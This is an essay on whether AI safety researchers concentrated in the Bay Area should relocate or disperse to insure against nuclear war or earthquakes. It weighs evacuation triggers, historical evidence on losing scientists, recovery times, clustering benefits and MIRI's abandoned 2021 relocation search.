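Events since 2022 test the triggers people proposed. A Berkeley researcher who left whenever the leaders of a nuclear country made threats would rarely have been home, and one who left whenever two nuclear powers fought would have left in 2025, when India and Pakistan did. Someone watching for a coup might have counted the Wagner mercenary group's march towards Moscow in June 2023. Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russia's strategic bombers also crossed a Russian "red line", according to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*. Samotsvety's trigger, by contrast, has not occurred.

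Leaving in response to what governments do with nuclear weapons is much cheaper than leaving in response to what they say, but it allows less time to get out.

Going home is harder to plan than leaving. One reader of Adamson's guide asked how to tell when to return, since the war might not end soon and each extra month away cost more. The reply was vague: watch forecasts and signs of de-escalation. The San Francisco resident who wanted to go early had a better rule. If most of the danger falls in the first couple of weeks after nuclear use, people can go back after a few weeks without another explosion. A fixed date also limits the losses from a false alarm, which would otherwise depend on how long people stay frightened.

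### Comparing a temporary move with a permanent one

In the earlier illustration, removing all of the hub's risk was worth about 49 hours of work a year for each researcher. Leaving on a warning removes only the part of that risk that people escape by getting out in time. The table uses the illustration's 0.2% yearly chance of a strike and a lower chance of 0.08%, which is roughly Samotsvety's March 2022 figure for San Francisco. It also uses Samotsvety's and Scoblic's estimates of the share of people who would get out of London in time. The last column assumes that each alarm takes 100 hours, the bottom of Piper's range.

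| Yearly chance of a strike | Share who get out | Value of leaving, hours a year | Worthwhile if alarms are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 75% | 37 | One every 3 years |
| 0.2% | 30% | 15 | One every 7 years |
| 0.08% | 75% | 15 | One every 7 years |
| 0.08% | 30% | 6 | One every 17 years |

Leaving passes most of these tests if the trigger is as rare as Samotsvety's, and nearly all of them if people also go somewhere convenient and lose 20 hours instead of 100. If the field loses three years of work per death instead of ten, alarms have to be about three times rarer for leaving to pass the same tests.

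A permanent move to a completely safe place would be worth the full 49 hours in the first row, minus the working time lost to it each year. With one alarm a decade, temporary departures would be worth 37 hours minus 10, or 27. The permanent move is therefore better only if each researcher loses less than about 22 hours a year to it, or roughly 1% of their working time. If only 30% of people would get out on a warning, the permanent move is better as long as the loss is below about 44 hours. The comparison depends heavily on whether researchers would leave, and 2022 provides little evidence about that.

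A permanent move protects people only if they are still there when war starts, and some can't afford to stay. According to a LessWrong commenter, the survival consultant Joel Skousen used to advise Americans to move to thinly populated areas, but after a few years many clients reported that they had run out of money because there was no way to earn a living there. He then put more weight on leaving at the first serious signs of war, for instance by having a family member learn to fly. The commenter thought conspiracy theories distorted Skousen's judgment, and his clients were not AI researchers, who can often work remotely.

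Temporary departures would also help the field even if only some researchers left. If half of the hub's 600 researchers left, a strike that killed everyone who stayed would cut the field's output by 16% instead of 37%. Those who already work remotely, have no children in school and have somewhere to stay could leave at the first trigger, while the rest waited for a stronger one.

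## What the field would lose

The estimates so far count each death as three or ten years of lost work, depending on how soon someone else could take over. There is some evidence to check those figures against. Economists have measured what happens to research when a field suddenly loses scientists, and at least one company has lost most of an office's staff in a single morning.

### Losing people and losing buildings

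In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombers destroyed many of these universities' buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared science departments that lost people in the dismissals with departments that lost buildings and equipment in the bombing.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. The effect of losing scientists lasted, but the effect of losing buildings and equipment did not. Waldinger told Clarivate, a research data company, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run", by which he meant about fifty years. Losing star scientists did the most harm, probably because good scientists attract other good scientists.

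The bombing result is reassuring about earthquakes, since even chemists and physicists recovered once they had somewhere to work.

The dismissals are harder to apply because Waldinger measured the output of departments, and many of the dismissed scientists went on working in Britain or the United States. Göttingen, one of the world's leading centres of mathematics before 1933, never regained that position, but mathematics continued elsewhere. So the study is good evidence that a hub may not recover from losing its people, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole. If the Bay Area lost most of its AI safety researchers, London might become the main hub.

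### What surviving colleagues lose

A scientist's death also affects collaborators in other cities. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured this among American medical researchers. The economists listed 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes, and found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Those who died had an average of 47 co-authors each. The economists paired each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator was still alive, and compared the two before and after the death.

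After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. It fell further for co-authors who worked on similar topics, but how closely or recently they had worked with the scientist made little difference. The scientist's connections to the main government funder did not matter either. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could replace. According to an MIT summary, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), projects already under way did not suffer, and the decline appeared only several years after the death.

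When a leading scientist dies and the output of 47 co-authors falls by 5% to 8%, the field loses the equivalent of two to four people's full output, in addition to the scientist's own work.

The insurance calculation leaves out this fall in survivors' productivity. In the illustration, the 400 researchers outside the hub still produce 63% of the field's earlier output after the other 600 die. If each survivor also became 5% to 8% less productive, that share would fall to between 58% and 60%. The correction is modest, and because the decline takes years to appear, it would hardly matter to someone who expects AI systems to take over safety research within a few years.

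The same line of research also includes a more hopeful finding. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of eminent life scientists who had died early with similar subfields that had no such death. Articles by the dead scientists' collaborators dropped sharply, but articles by everyone else increased. In a working-paper version covering 452 deaths, the increase averaged 8.6% and made up for the drop in collaborators' articles within about five years.

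Many of the newcomers had not worked in the subfield before. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited. The economists' explanation is that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

AI safety might also benefit from newcomers, since critics already worry that its funders and researchers think too much alike. But each subfield in the study had lost one leading person, and many trained life scientists in neighbouring subfields could move in. Nobody has studied a field that lost half its people at once.

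### Cantor Fitzgerald after 11 September

Cantor Fitzgerald, a firm that brokered trades in US government bonds, had its headquarters on the 101st to 105th floors of the World Trade Center's north tower. The attack of 11 September 2001 killed 658 of its 960 New York employees. Nobody in the office at the time survived, according to Fox News.

The bond market was due to reopen two days later. Cantor's 700-person London office took over the jobs of the missing New Yorkers, according to the magazine Institutional Investor. Its staff had to sort out a few thousand trades, worth billions of dollars, that the firm had made before the first plane struck. In less than 24 hours they also built a system for clearing government bond trades. Survivors in and around New York worked from a sales office in Connecticut, a disaster recovery site in New Jersey and the chief executive's apartment.

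Cantor had prepared for part of this. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, it built extra data centres in New Jersey and London and regularly switched between them and the one in New York. On 11 September the London centre took over automatically, according to The Washington Times (2002). Cantor was also lucky that three of its senior staff were not in the office. Its general counsel had stopped on the way to work to ask about a gym membership, its head of operations was still driving in, and its chief technology officer was on a fishing trip.

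The firm made a substantial profit in the last quarter of 2001. Its chief executive, Howard Lutnick, thought that rebuilding had taken about two years, and after ten years the firm was larger than before the attack. But so many brokers had died that Lutnick shut many of the trading desks, according to an article on the website of Haverford College, where he studied. Without its electronic trading platform, which needed no brokers, Cantor might have failed.

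Cantor Fitzgerald is famous because it survived, and firms that didn't would get less attention. It could also hire experienced brokers from its rivals, and former employees came back to help. An AI safety institute could likewise hire from universities and AI companies, unless the disaster had hit them too.

Cantor's London office could step in because its staff already did the same kind of work. An institute with 40 interpretability researchers in Berkeley and three fundraisers in London would have no one to continue the research if it lost its Berkeley office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have researchers on both sides of the Atlantic, but many small non-profits work from one city. They could still take Cantor's cheapest precautions by keeping copies of their code and data elsewhere and giving someone in another region the passwords and legal authority to pay staff.

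### How long replacement would take

AI safety is a newer field than 1930s physics or bond broking. The headcounts reported earlier were about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, nearly two-thirds of the 2025 staff would have joined within the previous three years. The 2025 count was probably more thorough, which would exaggerate the growth, but the typical researcher clearly hasn't been in the field long, so it shouldn't take long to train a replacement.

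If a field of 1,000 lost 600 people, it would be back to its 2022 size. Returning to 1,000 would take 4.8 years at the 21% annual growth estimated for technical staff, or 3.5 years at the 30% estimated for policy and other staff. The two headcounts imply growth of about 40% a year, which would shorten the recovery to 2.7 years.

Even once the field is back to 1,000 people, it will be smaller than it would have been without the disaster, because it would have kept growing. Whether it ever catches up depends on what limits its growth. If the limit is the number of experienced people who can train others, a field that loses 60% of its people stays 60% smaller than it would have been for as long as growth continues. If the limit is money and jobs, employers and funders can fill the empty posts and the gap closes.

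Money and jobs are probably a tighter limit than the supply of recruits. Training programmes turn away most applicants, and machine-learning researchers outside the field already have many of the necessary skills. About 11,000 of the 11,979 papers accepted by the two conferences mentioned earlier were on other subjects, so the pool of possible recruits is much larger than the field. But some of the best-known training programmes are in Berkeley, and a disaster there would kill or displace the people who run them when the field needed them most.

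As a rough estimate, suppose the field normally recruits 210 people a year and a disaster prompts it to recruit another 210 a year. The extra recruits would fill 600 empty posts in just under three years, so the average post would stay empty for about a year and a half. If each new person also worked at half the speed of the one they replaced for the first two years, that would add another year of lost work, for a total of about two and a half years per death. With only 100 extra recruits a year, the total would be four years.

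These figures are much closer to three years than to ten, so the three-year version of the insurance calculation is more realistic. In that version, splitting the hub into three is worth about two hours a year for each researcher. A few people would take far longer to replace, such as someone who has led a research programme for ten years or someone a government trusts for advice.

Most of the field's papers, and much of its code, are free online and stored on servers in many countries, which helps newcomers catch up. But Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang note that knowledge and techniques often stay partly unwritten long after a discovery and spread only within close-knit teams. AI companies also keep some of their safety work private because it concerns unreleased models, and a researcher in London couldn't easily reconstruct that work from published papers.

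### What AI systems can take over

AI agents now write much of the code in AI research and run a growing share of its experiments. This makes a disaster less damaging in some ways. A newcomer can ask an agent to explain a dead researcher's code, and survivors can have agents complete half-finished experiments. The effect would be like lowering the exponent in the insurance calculation. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the 400 survivors would keep 83% of the field's output instead of 63%.

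This only works if the computers survive, and a general nuclear war would probably cut the power to most data centres.

People also still choose which questions to study and decide whether to believe the answers. Their judgment is especially important in AI safety, where the research is partly about whether AI systems are trustworthy. If survivors gave more of the work to AI agents to make up for lost colleagues, they would be relying on the systems they were supposed to check, with fewer people to notice mistakes. Agents also make each researcher more valuable, so losing someone who directs a hundred of them is worse than losing someone who wrote all their own code. A newcomer may also need longer to learn the judgment the job requires.

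### Whether survivors' work would be worth more

A researcher's work might matter more or less after a disaster than before it. William Kiely, who calculated how many hours of work leaving London was worth, suggested in 2022 that a nuclear war could make a researcher's work matter more.

Kiely's scenario begins with a war between the United States and Russia that leaves London in ruins. China then becomes more likely than the West to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kiely supposed that China was less likely than the West to make AGI safe, so the risk of a catastrophe this century would be higher. Fewer qualified people would also be left to reduce that risk. Each surviving Western longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how the distant future turns out, might therefore make more difference than before.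 If that doubled the value of their lives, saving seven hours of life expectancy after the war would be as valuable as saving 14 hours today.

Kiely called this a possible story and was not confident that it held on average. The story has at least two weak points. The war would probably harm China even if no weapon hit it, and nuclear winter could cut its food production by more than half. Its government would be trying to prevent a famine, and might have little electricity or money to spare for training AI models.

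In Kiely's story, the surviving researchers also become more important without gaining influence. If Chinese companies built AGI, researchers in China would be best placed to make it safe. A researcher who had moved from Berkeley to a small town in Ontario could publish papers, but developers in Beijing might not read them. If Kiely is right about who would build AGI, training more safety researchers in China would be better insurance than moving researchers out of California.

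A similar disagreement arose under Piper's October 2022 post. One commenter thought their own work might be ten times as valuable after a nuclear exchange. They argued that such a crisis would make the world easier to change, including how people deal with threats to humanity's survival. They also had a broad range of skills, and with fewer people around, each survivor would have more influence. The commenter had used no multiplier for this when estimating the danger of staying in San Francisco, but thought three to five would better reflect their beliefs.

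Piper thought a full nuclear exchange would make her work much less valuable, but not worthless. In another comment she wrote that effective altruists would still have useful work to do after one, although many of their earlier priorities would no longer matter.

The insurance value of moving researchers depends heavily on how much their work after a disaster would count. In the illustration, removing all of the hub's risk was worth about 49 hours a year for each researcher. If work after the disaster counted three to five times as much, that would rise to roughly 150 to 250 hours. At ten times, it would be nearly 500 hours, a quarter of the working year, and almost any move to a safe place would be worthwhile. If the work counted only a fifth as much, the benefit would be about 10 hours.

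Scarcity alone can't justify such high multipliers. Under the square-root rule, one more researcher in a field of 400 adds about 1.6 times as much as one more in a field of 1,000. For that ratio to reach ten, the field would have to shrink to 10 people, and for it to reach three to five, the field would have to shrink to between 40 and 110. The insurance calculation already includes this effect, so adding a scarcity multiplier would count it twice.

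The commenter's other reason, that the world would be easier to change, has some historical support. Governments founded the United Nations within months of the end of the Second World War. But the American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which is closer to what AI safety researchers might want, failed the following year. Diplomats and officials negotiated these plans, and people with similar jobs would probably have the most influence after another war, while interpretability researchers without a data centre would have little to study. The people in AI safety with such jobs mostly work in Washington, London and Brussels, which Russia would have more reason to attack than Berkeley.

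### When a disaster also hits the AI companies

Any judgment about survivors' work also depends on what happens to the companies that build advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia are all headquartered in the Bay Area. A nuclear attack that destroyed the whole Bay Area hub would kill many of the people who make AI more powerful along with those who try to make it safe.

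The loss to AI safety depends on how much safety research people finish before very advanced AI arrives. A regional catastrophe would reduce the research done each year, but if it also delayed advanced AI, the field would have more years to work. The loss to AI safety may then be less serious, though the catastrophe would still be terrible in every other way.

Suppose the hub's 600 researchers all die when very advanced AI would otherwise be five years away. The table shows how the total safety research done before it arrives would change, measured in years of the field's normal output. In the first case, output stays at 63% of normal for three years and then recovers fully. In the second, it never recovers.

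| Delay to advanced AI | Field recovers after three years | Field never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| Six months | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| One year | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Three years | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Ten years | +8.9 | +4.5 |

If the field recovers, a delay of a little over a year makes up for the loss of 600 people. If it doesn't, the delay has to be about three years.

The table is too optimistic in counting every year of safety research equally. Researchers can't study the most advanced models until those models exist, so extra years spent on old models may be worth less than years spent on new ones. A field that had lost its leaders and most of its funding might also use the extra time badly.

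In 2026, a disaster that struck only the Bay Area would probably delay advanced AI by less than a year. Google DeepMind's London staff and the Chinese AI companies would keep working, and the delay would last only until they caught up with the leaders. It might be somewhat longer, since the companies that follow also learn from what the leaders release. The world would probably have less safety research before advanced AI arrived, and perhaps different companies in the lead.

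An earthquake would interrupt both safety research and AI development. If both lost the same amount of time, the two effects would roughly cancel. But a Hayward Fault earthquake would probably set back the safety non-profits around Berkeley more than the companies in San Francisco, and a San Andreas earthquake would do the reverse.

### War and the supply of chips

A war could delay AI by years even if nobody attacked California. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. Fighting over Taiwan would threaten the factories, and a war between NATO and Russia would threaten ASML.

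New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. That took about three and a half years, even with experienced engineers and with suppliers working normally. Replacing all of Taiwan's output during a war would surely take longer.

Losing the supply of new chips would slow AI progress without stopping it. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could still find more efficient ways to train models. If about half of recent progress has come from adding computing power, losing new chips for three and a half years would delay advanced AI by about a year and three-quarters. Computing power may matter more than this assumes. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that researchers' salaries make up a third of the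 cost of training AI models. If that is right and computing power makes up the rest, their method implies that losing half the computers would cut research effort by 37%, while losing half the researchers would cut it by 21%.

A delay of a year and three-quarters would more than make up for the loss of a hub that recovered in three years. A war over Taiwan might not kill any safety researchers, in which case the delay would give them more time.

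War can also speed up technological development. The Manhattan Project built the first nuclear weapons in about three years because the American government feared that Germany would build them first. Governments in a long conventional war might spend huge sums on military AI and leave little time for safety testing. They would also trust one another less, which would make it harder to agree on limits. Safety researchers would matter more in that case, and the war would not have killed them.

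A general nuclear war could delay advanced AI by decades, because countries would have to restore their food supplies, power grids and trade before anyone could rebuild chip factories. By then, most of today's AI safety researchers would have retired even if they had survived, so the main loss would be the knowledge they hadn't written down. Such a war could kill more researchers at once than any other, but the field would also have the most time to replace them.

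Spreading safety researchers across regions helps the field most when a disaster kills many of them but leaves the AI companies and their chip suppliers working. A fire or building collapse in downtown Berkeley could do that, but a second office across town would be enough protection. A single nuclear weapon that hit Berkeley or London might do it too, but such a strike is a small part of an already small risk.

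## What living apart costs

The main drawback of living apart is that researchers see less of one another. In the earlier illustration, splitting a hub of 600 people into three breaks even at seven hours of lost work per person a year, or two hours if the loss lasts three years. Whether dispersal can stay under that limit depends on the agglomeration benefit, the extra output people gain from working near others in their field.

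### What inventors gain from a large cluster

Inventors cluster even more tightly than AI safety researchers do. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) studied whether clustering made inventors more productive. He found that the ten largest clusters had 69% of American inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors.

Moretti followed 109,846 inventors from 1971 to 2007 and found that when an inventor's cluster (the others working in the same field and city) doubled in size, the inventor produced about 5% more patents (an elasticity of about 0.07). Talented people choose to live in Silicon Valley, so he compared the same person's patents at different times, especially before and after a move, and allowed for differences between cities, fields and employers. The improvement came after the move and not before it, so it isn't explained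 by inventors who were already improving moving to big clusters. But people tend to move when they find a better job, and some of the 5% may come from the job.

He also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak was the main technology employer. After 1996, digital photography ruined Kodak's business, and the city's cluster of inventors roughly halved. Inventors there at other companies in other fields became about 20% less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. That drop is four times what the general estimate predicts for a cluster that halves, so Rochester's decline probably hurt them in other ways too.

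Moretti's estimate implies that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if every city had the same number of inventors in each field.

Patents are a poor measure of AI safety research, which mostly produces papers, software and tests. The loss also depends on whom safety researchers learn from, which is unclear. If they learn mainly from one another, splitting 600 of them into three equal groups cuts each person's cluster to a third of its size and makes everyone about 7% less productive. If they learn from AI researchers in general, the 200 who stay in San Francisco lose almost nothing, and the loss for the rest depends on where they go. Moving to a city with a tenth as many AI researchers would make them about 15% less productive. London has far more than a tenth, so the loss there would be smaller.

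### Scientists whose colleagues disappeared

The Nazi dismissals of 1933 provide evidence against any benefit from having good colleagues nearby. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Within two years of taking power, the Nazi government had removed between 13% and 18% of them, depending on the subject. Some departments lost several people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the work of those who remained. If good colleagues in the same department make a scientist more productive, those who remained in the damaged departments should have published less, but Waldinger found no evidence that they did.

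Scientists who lost colleagues didn't become less productive, even when the missing colleagues were outstanding. Waldinger's 2008 working paper also looked for an effect among people in the same specialism, such as the theoretical physicists within one department, and found none.

This can be true even though, as he also found, the same departments declined for decades. A scientist who stayed in Göttingen could go on publishing as before, while the department filled its empty chairs with weaker people because it had lost the well-known scientists who used to attract strong candidates. For AI safety, this suggests that an experienced researcher who moves away from Berkeley may work just as well, but that a smaller hub will find it harder to recruit.

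In the working paper, however, a scientist who lost an average co-author published 12.5% less in physics and 16.5% less in chemistry. The whole effect came from people who had written together in the previous four years. The American study of sudden deaths found that it hardly mattered how recent the collaboration was, and nobody has explained the difference. But co-authors who move to different cities can keep writing together, unlike those separated by death.

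Waldinger thought local effects would be even weaker today, since German scientists of the 1930s had to discuss their work by letter. The strongest reason to doubt that his result applies to AI safety is that most people in the field are probably new to it. An earlier abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal for doctoral students, who didn't yet have a professional network elsewhere, and not at all for professors. Nearly two-thirds of the people in AI safety in 2025 had probably joined in the previous three years, so the field has many more people in the students' position than in the professors'.

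Not all the evidence on established academics agrees with Waldinger either. In France, a national contest determines where some academics work, which again separates the effect of a place from the choice to live there. *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, by Bosquet, Combes and others, uses this contest and finds that colleagues raise one another's output, even when they never write together. The effect was visible only within narrow groups matched by specialism, age and gender, and men gained about twice as much from other men as any other pairing did. A department-wide average could easily hide such an effect.

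### Working together at a distance

*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared teams in one place with teams spread over several cities, using 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. The spread-out teams were consistently less likely to produce a breakthrough. Their members shared the technical work at the end of a project but were less likely to think up the idea or design the study together. Most of this evidence, like Moretti's on inventors and Waldinger's on chemists, comes from before good video calls, so the gap may be smaller now.

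Brucks and Levav (2022) found in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* that pairs who met by video came up with fewer creative ideas than pairs who met in person, both in a laboratory and among engineers at a company with offices in several countries. The pairs who met by video were at least as good at choosing which idea to pursue.

The study closest to AI safety work is probably *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), which covers software engineers at a large American company whose teams were sometimes split between two buildings a few blocks apart. Engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more written comments on their code than engineers with a teammate in the other building, and most of that advantage vanished when the pandemic sent everyone home. Even one distant teammate reduced the comments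 exchanged among those who still sat together. Sitting together also reduced how much code people wrote, especially senior engineers, who spent the time teaching. So a team that disperses may produce more this year but have less capable people in five years.

### The premium as a share of the field's output

The table applies these results to the illustration, in which 600 of the field's 1,000 researchers work in one hub that splits into three equal groups. It uses the square-root rule and a 2,000-hour working year.

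| Assumption about nearby colleagues | Output lost per researcher | Hours a year | Field's yearly output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local effect (Waldinger) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth of Moretti's effect | 1.5% | 30 | 0.5% |
| Moretti's full effect | 7% | 150 | 2.2% |
| Whole-city effect used earlier | 15% | 300 | 4.7% |

The second row is a guess. It allows for video calls, for experienced researchers losing little by moving, and for people still living among other AI researchers in any sensible new hub. The loss is plausibly between about zero and 2% of the field's yearly output, with a middle estimate of about 0.5%.

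Splitting the hub saves 0.10% a year if each loss lasts ten years and 0.03% if it lasts three. The middle estimate is at least five times too high for the split to break even, which would require a cluster effect about a twentieth of Moretti's. Moving all 600 researchers to hypothetical places with no risk would save 0.74% a year if each loss lasts ten years, which could justify the middle estimate, and 0.22% if it lasts three. No such places exist, and the people who want to live apart mostly have London or Boston in mind.

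Even if Waldinger's estimate of zero is right, the split is still hard to justify, because moving takes time. If 400 people each lose two working weeks to packing, flat-hunting and paperwork, that averages about 53 hours for each of the hub's 600 researchers. Spread over ten years, that is about five hours a year, most of the seven that the split is worth.

Savings on pay could outweigh the disadvantages of living apart, because the Bay Area is one of the most expensive places in the world to employ people. If an organisation's staff accepted about 7% less pay in a cheaper city, it could hire enough extra people to make up for Moretti's full effect. The organisation should then want to move even if there were no risk of a disaster.

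### MIRI tries to leave Berkeley

MIRI, an AI safety organisation whose staff worked in Berkeley, has spent a long time trying to leave the Bay Area and has written down its reasons. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and began to rely more on remote work. That autumn, an employee told LessWrong readers that MIRI was very seriously considering a permanent move, perhaps to New Hampshire or the area around Toronto.

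The employee listed eight kinds of consideration that people at MIRI were discussing. One was the "tail risk of things suddenly getting much worse", such as nuclear attacks or the public suddenly tolerating violence. Others included the expense of moving, the quality of government, the local culture, visas and the weather.

In May 2021 MIRI announced that it would move "with high probability". According to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021), it wanted a campus, or a few buildings with room for more. It had about 18 researchers and 10 other staff, and was looking for at least 20 acres and preferably more than 50. The site had to be quiet and close to nature but within reach of a city with restaurants and taxis. The most important criterion was whether researchers could think clearly there, followed by whether staff would like living there and whether the place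 would be good for meeting people and hiring.

Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member, led the search for a campus. He and a colleague spent hundreds of hours narrowing a long list to 30 areas, all in the United States. Two of these, Bellingham and Peekskill, had suitable properties. Bellingham is a town of 90,000 in Washington State, between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. Peekskill is a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI also liked southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno but had found no campus there. It thought there was an even chance that it would give up on the campus and rent offices in a city like Reno.

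MIRI's criteria for choosing a place don't include war, earthquakes or pandemics. The closest ones are whether a place would feel safe if American society became more chaotic, and whether it seemed prone to riots or political violence. The announcement also has ten questions about Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks around Peekskill.

Disasters came up only when readers raised them. A doctoral student recommended Pittsburgh partly because it was supposedly the least disaster-prone large city in the country. Another reader asked whether the Bellingham site was in a tsunami zone. MIRI replied that its quick, low-confidence estimate was a 3% chance of a major earthquake every ten years. The Bay Area's Hayward and Rodgers Creek faults alone have about a 13% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake over the same period. Bellingham may well have been safer, but nobody at MIRI offered that as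 a reason to move there, and the two figures may not cover the same size of earthquake.

The main objection was that hiring would be harder. Someone who worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field, wrote in a personal capacity that both towns were too far from a major city and that this would "seriously hamper" MIRI's ability to hire good people. The same person expected the distance to deter people with working partners most, because couples can find two jobs much more easily in a large city. A student who had lived in Bellingham loved the place but agreed that most people who left did so for lack of work. Remote jobs have since made this a little easier, but a partner who is a nurse or a teacher still needs a job nearby.

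Other readers doubted that staff would stay. One person who expected to take part in the move, and who gets severe winter depression, put the chance of quitting within a year or two near Seattle at about 40%. A reader suggested buying land in Orinda, a few miles east of Berkeley, because an hour's drive would preserve everyone's friendships and a move to a town without any local rationalists would make MIRI insular. (That would have done nothing about earthquakes, and the reader thought wildfire was its big drawback.)

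On 28 June 2021 Borgeson announced that MIRI would stay. The main reason was that its research strategy was in doubt. The previous December, MIRI had reported that its senior staff were more pessimistic about the approach they had been pursuing since 2017, and it didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two to five years. It also planned to let more staff live and work elsewhere. Bellingham had come to seem too isolated and too dark in winter. MIRI thought the risk of disability from Lyme disease might be high enough to rule out Peekskill, but it was still looking into this when it ended the search. A year later, a commenter on another forum attributed the decision to the importance of the established community, which is close to MIRI's concern about isolation but wasn't its main reason.

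MIRI was right to worry about the upfront burden of moving. If a move takes two weeks of each person's time, that is eight hours per person per year for an organisation that stays for ten years, and 40 for one that changes its plans after two. AI safety organisations change their plans often, so 40 hours is the realistic figure for most of them.

Even a successful move would have given the field very little insurance. MIRI wanted to put 28 people on a single site, where one wildfire could have stopped everyone's work. At seven hours a year per person, dispersal would have been worth about 200 hours a year to a group that size, and the search for a site alone took more than that.

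### Concentration for work, dispersal for recruitment

MIRI's search overlapped with a wider argument among rationalists about whether to leave Berkeley. The pandemic had emptied many of their shared houses, and for a few months it seemed possible that everyone would regroup somewhere else.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who lived in the Bay Area, called the area "a terrible place to live in many ways" but still made the best-known case for staying. An institute can hire a top programmer more easily near San Francisco than in Montevideo or Phoenix, provided it pays enough to cover the rent. People trying to spread effective altruism benefit from meeting Berkeley and Stanford professors. People who occasionally read LessWrong but haven't joined the community are more likely to live in the Bay Area than in any other place the community could move to.

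He also suggested that rationalists could organize a move the way the Free State Project did, but with fewer people, perhaps 50. In that project, libertarians pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up. But when the project reached that number in 2016, only about 2,000 people had moved.

A MIRI employee who writes as mingyuan had started the discussion and later summarized it, reaching a similar conclusion. Mingyuan estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. Mingyuan and housemates went through the names of everyone they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Mingyuan disliked the Bay Area more than most but still recommended staying, with Boston as the second choice and Oxford as the third. Mingyuan thought only nuclear war would justify leaving all large cities, and it seemed too unlikely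 to plan around.

Vaniver, who had helped revive LessWrong, thought concentration helped the community get work done, while dispersal helped it recruit. Vaniver's ideal was to have every organisation in one place and a healthy local group near every major university and technology centre. Vaniver's own experience fits both claims. The groundwork for the revival happened in Austin, but the colleague who went on to lead it made up his mind at a New Year's party in the Bay Area.

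The evidence on inventors and co-authors supports the first half of that view, though not very strongly. The second half matters more here because it could eliminate the premium.

### The case for more hubs

The LessWrong post *There should be more AI safety hubs*, written after the pandemic, proposes shared offices for the field in cities that have many technical workers but few or no safety organisations, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. The offices would house new organisations, independent researchers and student groups, and the post's case for them does not involve disasters.

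The main argument is that a new graduate can move to Berkeley for a job, but a 40-year-old engineer with a mortgage and children at school often can't, however convinced they are that the work matters. The same goes for someone who wants to found an organisation. The post also argues that concentrating researchers in one place leads to groupthink, and that British and Californian researchers already have different enough priorities to correct one another. People who work remotely would get an office to share with others.

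The post gives four arguments against its proposal. The people capable of starting a good hub have other valuable things to do, and offices cost money. Researchers won't gather in a city until it has an office, but there is nobody to fill the office until they do. And a new hub might draw people away from San Francisco, London or Washington, where they would have done better work.

The third objection has at least one counterexample. The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub wasn't from Portugal and noticed that the country had nothing like it. According to *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, interested people "were already there, they just needed somewhere to go". Another outsider started a hub in Singapore with help from a local contact. Both are success stories, and nobody has counted the hubs that failed to fill their desks or checked how many of the people who came went on to do useful research.

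Some years earlier, *AI risk hub in Singapore* had made a different argument for the same city. If many people in the West already work on AI risk, an extra person there adds less than each of the first few would in Asia. The author was extremely unsure of the numbers but liked Singapore because people there speak English, so Westerners could help start the hub.

A small gain in recruitment is worth more than all the insurance. Under the square-root rule, adding two researchers to a field of 1,000 raises its output by 0.10%, the same amount that splitting the hub of 600 into three saves. Offsetting Moretti's full effect would take about 45 extra researchers. So a new hub in Seattle is worthwhile if it brings in ten engineers who would never have moved to Berkeley, and any protection it gives against a Bay Area earthquake is an extra benefit.

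A regional hub makes up for the drawbacks of separation only if it recruits new people. If it merely relocates researchers from Berkeley, it has the same drawbacks without adding anyone to the field. It is hard to tell how many recruits are new to the field, since some of the engineers would have moved to California eventually. But this is easier to find out than the probability of nuclear war, because the hub's founders can ask the engineers.

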